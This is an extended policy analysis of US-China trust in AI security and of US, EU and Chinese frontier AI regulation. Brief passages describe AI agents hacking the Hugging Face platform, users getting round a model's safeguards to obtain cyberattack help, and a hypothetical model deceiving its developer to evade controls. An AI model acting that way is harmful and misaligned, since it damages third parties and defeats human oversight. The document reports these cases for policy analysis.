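The security dilemma can apply to research as well as weapons. A government that expects its rival to use a lead in AI against it will want its own companies to hurry, which leaves them less time for safety work. If fear drives the race, anything that reduced that fear would give both sides more time.

There is some evidence of this on both sides. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to take over much of Liu's work. Liu sees no point in holding back when others would carry on, and writes of having "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu also does not trust Anthropic and OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. In the United States, technology and defence companies cited the Chinese threat when pressing for more military spending on AI, according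 to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

But Liu is talking mainly about competing companies, which would go on competing even if the two governments trusted each other completely. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and they race each other. The American lobbying also suggests that some of the fear was useful to the people spreading it, and they would have little reason to stop. Trust between states would therefore remove only one cause of haste, though an important one, because a government that considers slowing its own companies soon hears the objection that China will not slow down.

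### What a treaty cannot foresee

AI changes so quickly that every agreement will leave some cases uncovered, and in those cases the parties have to rely on each other's good faith. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power used to train a model, and a laboratory in one of them then finds a way to reach the same ability with a tenth as much. Its government can tell the other country or quietly use the method. The agreement doesn't cover that choice, so inspectors would correctly report that both countries were complying either way.

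International law already requires states to carry out treaties in good faith, but that duty doesn't help a government detect bad faith. Negotiators can plan for problems that arise after signing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials discussed doubts about their arms agreements and events the texts had not foreseen. A treaty can also expire after a year or two, or let a party leave at short notice.

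Such clauses work well when a state that leaves can recover what it has lost. They would protect it much less if its rival had by then gained a long head start. Good faith therefore matters most in an agreement about the pace of frontier research and much less in one about reporting accidents. Relying on good faith is trust in Hoffman's stricter sense, the kind two suspicious governments will find hardest to form. An ambitious treaty thus needs trust that may not be available.

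### Xiao Qian's route

Xiao, writing in April 2025, accepts that trust between states is missing. Xiao divides trust into credibility, predictability and reliability, and finds all three weak. Mutual suspicion has made credibility impossible, and Trump's early second-term foreign policy made predictability scarce. AI is itself unreliable, since models invent facts and nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers.

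Xiao would have each government begin by setting red lines, the sensitive areas it will not discuss, and resist enlarging them. The two could then exchange views on less sensitive subjects, such as AI safety principles and best practices. Each would learn how the other thinks and become better at predicting what it will do, and trust would gradually grow. As a sign that this is possible, Xiao points to the AI resolutions that the two countries sponsored together at the UN General Assembly in 2024.

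This order is more practical than Han's because the first steps require hardly any trust. Starting with a list of forbidden subjects also makes a refusal to discuss one of them less likely to look like bad faith. The weak point is the promise not to enlarge the list. Nobody could enforce it, and each government would decide for itself what its security requires. Xiao's account of how the distrust arose is also one-sided. It describes American investment screening, export controls and blacklists at length but no comparable Chinese measures.

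In Xiao's plan, trust is the result of cooperation, not its basis. This makes the plan easier to defend than Han's view of trust as a "cornerstone", but it also means accepting that cooperation can begin without trust.

### The lead that might not come back

The most serious objection is that a government may misplace its trust and have no chance to correct the mistake. Amodei's September essay, quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, called on AI companies to slow down, but said any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, chiefly China. His reasoning assumes that Chinese projects would continue at full speed, overtake American companies that slowed by more than their lead, and take safety risks that American companies try to prevent. It also assumes that if the Chinese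 projects avoided an accident, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei also regards the next three to five years as the period when AI matters most in geopolitics, which implies that a country could not easily recover a lead lost in that time.

If the premises hold, a state would have to be almost certain it could trust its rival before cooperating, as in the earlier example of a rival's secret breakthrough.

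Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei has asserted the danger without demonstrating it. To field drones, a country needs minerals, factories, energy and trained military units as well as a better model, and an advantage on a benchmark may last only until the next release. Bauschard also criticizes Amodei for warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is partly unfair, since Amodei treats an accident and a successful Chinese project as separate dangers. Shultz's objection is harder to answer: Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers are careless, and the incidents of 2026 make it difficult to claim that American ones are careful.

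Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, estimates in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. With that lead, American companies that slowed down alone and stayed within Amodei's limit could not get the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain for safety research. Chhabra thinks the lead might be about 18 months if Chinese companies could not use distillation, which is still less than two years. Amodei therefore needs a wider lead, Chinese cooperation or both, and he asks for both.

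Despite these weaknesses, the objection defeats rational trust as a basis for any agreement that puts the lead at risk. Even a modest chance of irreversible Chinese domination is enough to make a self-interested government refuse such an agreement. The objection doesn't defeat trust where the stakes are small. Amodei thinks the two countries could agree to ban the use of AI in making weapons for bioterrorism, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he applauds the incident channel, which is environmental trust in Han's terms.

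Many safety measures would also put very little of America's lead over China at risk. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that is roughly right, the United States could adopt those measures without any assurance from China. It would need trust only for measures that put much more of its lead at risk, such as a long slowdown.

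### Cheap talk

One argument against making trust the basis of AI security is that it rewards the side that is better at appearing sincere. A government that plans to cheat can still talk about trust. A state that is behind may hope that its rival will pause during talks, and a state that is ahead may be happy to talk for years while its lead grows. Either may also ask for a concession as proof of goodwill.

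Both governments have grounds for this suspicion. China complained about trade restrictions at the Geneva talks, so an American sceptic could take its appeals for trust as a request for chips. Welch writes that recent engagement between the two countries has produced little except frustration. Chinese officials could point to what Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, said about AI talks in July 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her argument that without dialogue the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This is a good reason for Washington to talk, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say as little as possible.

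This objection is strongest against value trust, because a government gives up less by declaring common values than by offering anything else. It is weaker against environmental trust. A government can use a communication channel to stall, but the other side loses little by keeping it open and will notice if its messages go unanswered. The objection still leaves room for a rule that each side gives something up only when the other does. Neither would suspend export controls or slow its research just because talks were going well. Kydd's costly signals fit this rule, but Han's "consensus on mutual trust" does not.

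### Are matching interests enough?

Some people think that trust is unnecessary. They argue that two states will keep an agreement if both gain from it, and that trust won't stop a state that would gain more by breaking it. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and gave large quantities of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, later led the campaign to success. The two governments were enemies throughout, but neither had anything to gain from smallpox. A ban on AI-assisted bioterrorism might work the same way. "Even the Chinese don't want that," Amodei told CBS News, a remark Shultz found condescending.

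Where interests don't yet match, a powerful state can try to change them. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. This assumes that China would respond to pressure by bargaining, but it might instead work harder to do without American technology.

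The objection is right about value trust, which the smallpox campaign did not need, but it is much less damaging to rational trust. As the stag hunt shows, two sides with matching interests may still fail to cooperate. To act on a common interest, a government has to believe that the other side also sees it and will act on it. Han calls this belief rational trust. Smallpox was an easy case because it hardly mattered whether the other side could cheat.

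Interests also change. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact in August 1939 because both wanted to divide Poland and neither wanted to fight the other yet. Twenty-two months later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Stalin, who had dismissed repeated warnings, was unprepared. If two governments agree to slow AI because both fear it, one may later lose that fear, perhaps after a breakthrough in controlling its models. Under a narrower proposal, each government would keep checking whether the other's interests had changed since it signed, rather than rely on a shared feeling.

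### Values out of reach

Han calls value trust a "key condition" for trust in AI governance. The American and Chinese governments disagree about individual rights, free speech and whether anyone may remove the ruling party, and neither is likely to change its position for the sake of AI security. Xiaojun Li (2026) surveyed people in both countries for *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* and found that each group trusted its own government most to govern AI and the rival's least. The survey didn't measure officials' views, but it suggests that a leader would gain little support at home by claiming to share the other side's values.

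Some distrust also concerns a rival's political system rather than its conduct. In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic argued that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. If the objection is to the Chinese political system, good Chinese conduct on AI can't remove it. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China as dogma, regardless of contrary evidence. That may be too harsh, since there is plenty of evidence about how authoritarian governments use technology. But reassurance can't change a belief that would persist whatever the rival did.

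The objection rules out value trust between these two governments, but the rest of Han's proposal can work without it. An article in China Daily (2025) argues that the world doesn't need one comprehensive agreement, because different models of AI governance can compete, inform each other and limit each other's excesses. Governments would then cooperate on particular dangers without trying to reconcile their philosophies. They would still need some confidence in each other's honesty to handle unforeseen cases, but a long record of kept promises could provide it without any agreement about rights.

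### Deterrence and a secured lead

Opponents of trust usually prefer either deterrence or a secured lead. Deterrence means threatening a rival with enough harm that it decides not to attack. A secured lead means staying so far ahead that the rival's intentions matter less. Both depend on assumptions about the rival, as trust does.

| Basis | What it assumes about the rival | What happens if this is false |
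|---|---|---|
| Trust | It will keep its word, from interest or principle | It cheats and may get ahead |
| Deterrence | It fears retaliation and controls its own AI | It attacks anonymously, or its AI does damage that nobody ordered |
| Secured lead | It can't catch up without foreign technology, and will put up with being behind | It finds another way to catch up, or acts before the gap widens |

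The case for deterrence comes mostly from nuclear history. In *The AI Trilemma*, an interview from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, one speaker points out that atomic bombs were dropped in war only while the United States alone had them. Once others had them too, using one became too dangerous. The comparison works for a deliberate attack that the victim can trace, but works badly for the incidents of 2026. A threat can't deter a malfunctioning model, and retaliating against its owner for an accident could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Deterrence also does nothing to stop criminals who have stolen a model.

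Anthropic argues for securing America's lead in AI. Chips are the main bottleneck, and according to an analysis the company cites, Huawei will reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, and believes stricter controls would stop it. If Chinese engineers are also finding more efficient methods, stricter controls will achieve less than the company expects.

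The assumption that China will accept being behind looks even weaker. Amodei wrote that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and Global Times quoted the sentence in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei does not speak for the American government, and the criticism did not stop Xi from visiting Washington the same month. But Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to matching human intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort while they still could. A lead large enough to make one side feel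 safe may therefore drive the other to desperate measures. It also wouldn't protect the leading country from its own models, which caused most of the known incidents of 2026.

Both alternatives still require some trust. A threat works only if the rival believes it will be left alone if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to hold back. Similarly, China would accept second place only if it believed the United States would not use its lead to dominate it. Under either policy, China would have to trust the American government, even if the American government did not trust China. Trump made that harder shortly before Xi's visit by writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

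## How do the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI?

Governments that make promises to each other about AI need domestic law to apply those promises to the companies that build the models. Scholars often describe the three main regulatory systems using labels from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who calls American regulation market-driven, European regulation rights-driven and Chinese regulation state-driven. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a two-part survey by the researcher Xiaotong Sun, starts from these labels but also cites the scholar Wenlong Li's objection that they hide the disputes inside each system and the gap between written rules and enforcement.

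Six questions make the systems easier to compare: who must follow the rules, which harms they cover, when models are checked, who checks them, who sees the results, and how violations are punished.

### The American federal government

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so federal policy comes mostly from the president. In 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and on June 2 Trump signed a new order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

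The order's provisions on frontier models deal only with hacking. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models reach that level. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect their trade secrets. They may also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can secure critical infrastructure.

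The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. PPC Land, a marketing news site, instead described them as a period before public release. Taking part is voluntary. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and these provisions may not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, went to court to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect the British government's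 AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced two Anthropic models off the market by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of users. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to tell them how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in an AI newsletter.

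On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, software or models to foreigners or giving them access. The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. American law can treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

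Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, calls this order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also explains how, under such an order, a company could export a model without knowing it. For example, the company might have built Fable 5 into sales software that sends prompts to the model automatically, and a foreign employee might use that software.

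In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the directive gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the problem only orally. The company understood the problem to be that users could get round the safeguards by asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government's silence left outsiders with little to compare with the company's account. Whoever is right about the danger, it is awkward for the government that, according to Anthropic, American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, yet another part of the government withdrew it three days after the launch.

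The government let selected public bodies use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards that send some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The claim that the United States now licenses frontier models first came from the political right. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was in fact an involuntary approval system. That day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a few partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch.

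In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the argument at length. It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's best model will treat a request as an order. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the October article on the unpublished framework, so the two count as one source. Still, a progressive think tank and a right-leaning one agree on the claim, which gives it some weight.

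The US arrangement is closer to a veto than to a licensing system, which usually has published conditions, a body that applies them and some way to appeal. A developer that released a powerful model tomorrow without telling anyone would break no published federal rule on pre-release review, but the Commerce Department could have the model offline by the evening. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* likewise describes the June order as reflecting the administration's usual preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rule-making.

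Most of these critics would accept the power if it came with a procedure. The Center for American Progress concedes the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statute. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating such a bill in September. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

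### California, New York and Illinois

For now, the American statutes aimed at frontier models are state laws. California's came first, in September 2025, and took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

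The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

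A large developer must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months or so, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers may black out trade secrets if they explain why. A model needs no approval under this law, and the state cannot use the law to stop its release. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

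Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Stealing a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt. When OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, there were no reports of deaths or of damage close to $1 billion. The incident would probably have been reportable only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had thereby made a catastrophe materially more likely. The first American law written for losses of control may therefore not cover one of the best-known cases to date.

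New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same computing threshold. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's note, the main difference from California's law is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and they pay for the office's work, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

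Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that also starts in January 2027. From January 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must know the subject, neither side may have a financial stake in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. State officials receive a redacted report, and the public gets a summary and the redacted version within 30 days. A first violation of the law can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outsider to check what a developer reports about itself. However, the auditor checks whether the company has kept to its own plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass.

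Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws are similar enough to form "a de facto national compliance standard", since no large developer would build a separate model for each state. The Trump administration wants to replace them. In December 2025 the president ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to seek a uniform federal policy from Congress (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In March 2026 the White House proposed that states stop regulating how companies develop models. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and Congress has been reluctant to act. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

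### The European Union's risk classes

The EU has a single statute, the AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. It binds any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act regulates uses of AI, which it sorts into four classes. *Navigating the AI regulatory landscape* (Perboli, Simionato and Pratali, 2025) gives examples of each.

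The EU's AI Act bans uses that carry an unacceptable risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and live facial recognition in public places. The police may still use live facial recognition in a few cases, such as a search for a kidnapped child. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and the control of power or water supplies. Companies may sell systems for these uses only after a conformity assessment shows that the systems meet requirements on data, documentation, security and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

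Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk uses, including hiring. Independent bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval. National authorities can inspect afterwards. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other violations.

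### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Classes based on use don't fit frontier models well, because the same model may write a student's essay and screen job applicants. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, in force since August 2, 2025. Providers must document how they built their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

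Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it is much broader than California's definition, which is based on deaths and financial damage.

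A code of practice, published in July 2025 after consultations with nearly 1,000 participants, turns these duties into procedures. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model before they put it on the market, and in many cases must use outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

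The AI Office doesn't approve models before release either, but since August 2, 2026 it has had stronger powers than any American state. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

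These powers were not yet in force when the Commission sought access to Mythos, so it had to negotiate with Anthropic rather than require access under the Act. On June 1, the day before Trump signed his order, the Commission confirmed that the two had reached an agreement.

### The European delays

The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "Digital Omnibus" package that it expected to save European businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The deadline would move to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

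The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. European standards bodies are writing them in ten areas, and released the first draft for public comment, on quality management, only in October 2025. A company can hardly show that its system is accurate enough before the required level of accuracy has been set. But the Act allowed the Commission to issue its own temporary specifications instead, so the delay was also a choice in favour of industry.

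The member states' governments and the European Parliament settled their positions on the Commission's package in March 2026 and began to negotiate a final text. The original rules would otherwise start to apply on August 2. Both restored some duties the Commission had tried to remove and added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

### China: registration before public release

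China regulates AI through separate rules for particular uses rather than a single statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other ministries issue these rules, and Chinese officials describe the approach as taking small steps. The most important rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven departments issued together in 2023.

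The Interim Measures bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies, whose services the regulator can have blocked. They do not apply to a laboratory or company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. The Measures first address political harms, requiring providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermine national unity. Providers must also guard against discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and work to make the output accurate. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* also mentions duties concerning the sources of training data.

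In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot, needs a security assessment and an entry in the regulator's algorithm register. The company first tests its own model. A technical document from February 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. This last limit keeps companies from passing with a chatbot that avoids every question about China. The application then goes to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself, and after that to the national office.

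The company may open the service to the public only after this. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. By the end of March 2025, 346 services were registered. An app that merely uses a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the Interim Measures, order it to correct the fault or, in serious cases, order it to suspend the service. Fines come from other laws. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to deal with illegal content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), with separate fines for the managers responsible. The authorities can also close an app or revoke a company's business licence, which would worry a large provider far more than the fine.

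### China's rules on labels, ethics and frontier risks

Since September 2025, China has required providers and platforms to label AI-generated content in two ways. One label must be visible or audible, such as a line of text on a picture. The other sits in the file's metadata, where software can read it and trace the file to its source. In December 2025 the regulator also published draft rules for AI companions, which would restrict emotional manipulation and give minors extra protection.

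The amended Cybersecurity Law is the first national statute in China to mention AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk assessment. These commitments apply to the government and don't specify what the developer of a powerful model should test.

China addresses dangers such as a model escaping control mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The revised version covers loss of control, misuse of open-source models and help with weapons of mass destruction. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

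Ethics reviews may come to matter more. Under trial guidelines that ten departments issued in April 2026, organisations working on AI must set up internal ethics committees. Some projects also need an expert review organised by government departments. These include systems that can sway public opinion or human emotions, and systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake. This could involve the state in a project well before public release. But the need for expert review depends on the system's intended use, so a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at hacking might not require one.

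### Where the usual labels mislead

Bradford's label for the United States fits how the government describes itself. The White House opposes any new federal AI regulator, and Congress has not imposed binding safety duties on developers. But in June 2026, within three days of a commercial model's release, the government cut off access to it for what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, without publishing its reasons. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this pattern of interventions in particular companies a "shadow AI policy". Bradford's label also doesn't account for US state laws, which govern frontier developers more directly than any federal statute.

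The label "rights-driven" suits the AI Act's bans and its high-risk class. It also suits an earlier case from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for about four weeks. It is a weaker description of the Act's method, which comes from the rules on the safety of products such as toys and lifts, and of the chapter on frontier models, which is largely about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's proposed delay also counts against the label, because it would postpone the rules on hiring, policing and credit, where individual rights are most at stake, but keep the original date for the frontier duties.

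The Chinese label is accurate for political content, which the state controls before a chatbot reaches the public, but the law gives the state less control over dangerous research. A Chinese laboratory that trained a powerful model and used it only internally would need no registration under the Interim Measures, while a large developer in California would have to send the state government regular summaries of the risks. Much Chinese AI regulation is ordinary consumer and business law. In February 2026, for example, the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition in AI, including fake DeepSeek websites.

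Written law only partly explains how China and the United States regulate AI. The Chinese Communist Party can put pressure on a company's executives without citing any AI rule, and the American government did something similar when it asked OpenAI to limit a launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that vetting models before release could make Washington resemble Beijing. The comparison has some basis. The Center for American Progress points to an order against "woke AI", signed by Trump in July 2025, that requires models sold to the federal government to be ideologically neutral. But that order covers only what the government buys, while China's rules on political content apply to any chatbot offered to the public. Developers in both countries still have to guess what the government will tolerate, whereas in the EU they can look up most of it in the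 Official Journal.

Sun's second article finds that the three systems have more in common than their labels suggest, because all of them concentrate on higher risks and require some transparency (the University of Turku survey gives the labelling of AI-generated content as the clearest example). This is broadly true, but the systems measure risk differently. US federal officials consider a model's hacking ability, while US states consider computing power and possible deaths. The EU considers computing power and a system's purpose, and China considers a system's influence on the public. A model could therefore pass one of these tests without being assessed on the others.

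| | US federal government | California, New York, Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Nobody under the June order; any developer that receives an export control directive | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above all those with revenue over $500 million | Anyone supplying AI in the EU, with extra duties for models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
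| Which harms count? | Hacking, and national security generally | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society | Political and illegal content first, then discrimination, privacy and inaccuracy |
| When does a check take place? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, or at any time by directive | By the day of release; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Before sale for high-risk uses (delay proposed to December 2027 or later); before and after release for frontier models | Before public release |
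| Who checks? | The National Security Agency and other agencies | The developer; an independent auditor in Illinois | The provider, then national authorities or the AI Office | The provider, then the internet regulator |
| Who sees the result? | The government and the developer | The public, with redactions; state officials for internal risks | Authorities; the public sees summaries | The regulator; the public sees only a list of services |
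| What are the penalties? | None under the order; withdrawal and criminal penalties under export law | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Up to 7% of turnover for banned uses and 3% for frontier models; withdrawal | Suspension or closure; fines up to 10 million yuan |

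## Which differences between the three systems obstruct cooperation on AI security?

Some obstacles to cooperation between the United States, the European Union and China come from differences between their AI laws. Lawyers could in principle remove these obstacles by making the laws the same. Obstacles with other causes, such as the rivalry between the United States and China, would remain even if all three adopted identical laws.

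### Different ideas of danger

The three systems are designed to address different dangers. Chinese regulators check a chatbot for political content before anything else, and European law gives great weight to fundamental rights. American policymakers are mainly concerned with national security and staying ahead in AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for American federal agencies, listed the aims of its AI guidance as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security".

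As a result, passing a test in one country is of little use in another. An American hacking test, for example, does not measure whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

Some scholars think the disagreement extends beyond law. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that defining AI risk has itself become a form of international competition. Dong contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation anyone can measure. Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover, so governments promote the definition that suits them. American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models makes American companies look both dangerous and indispensable. The European emphasis on "trustworthy AI" builds on the EU's experience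 of regulating data, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Companies do the same when they choose safety benchmarks on which their own models score well.

If Dong is right, identical rules would only move the argument to what the words mean and who writes the tests. In a White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation could remove guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). So American officials also worry about a model's political slant, and both governments could sign a ban on politically biased AI and then enforce it against opposite answers.

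But Dong gives no example of talks that failed because the parties defined risk differently, and the account of the American position is out of date. By September 2026 Trump was arguing that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States. The definitions also overlap. California's law, the EU's code of practice and China's voluntary framework all cover loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and governments could cooperate on those dangers while disagreeing about the rest. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought even less agreement was needed. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, she took the view that Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries. A week later they agreed on an incident channel, although they used different names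 for the technology.

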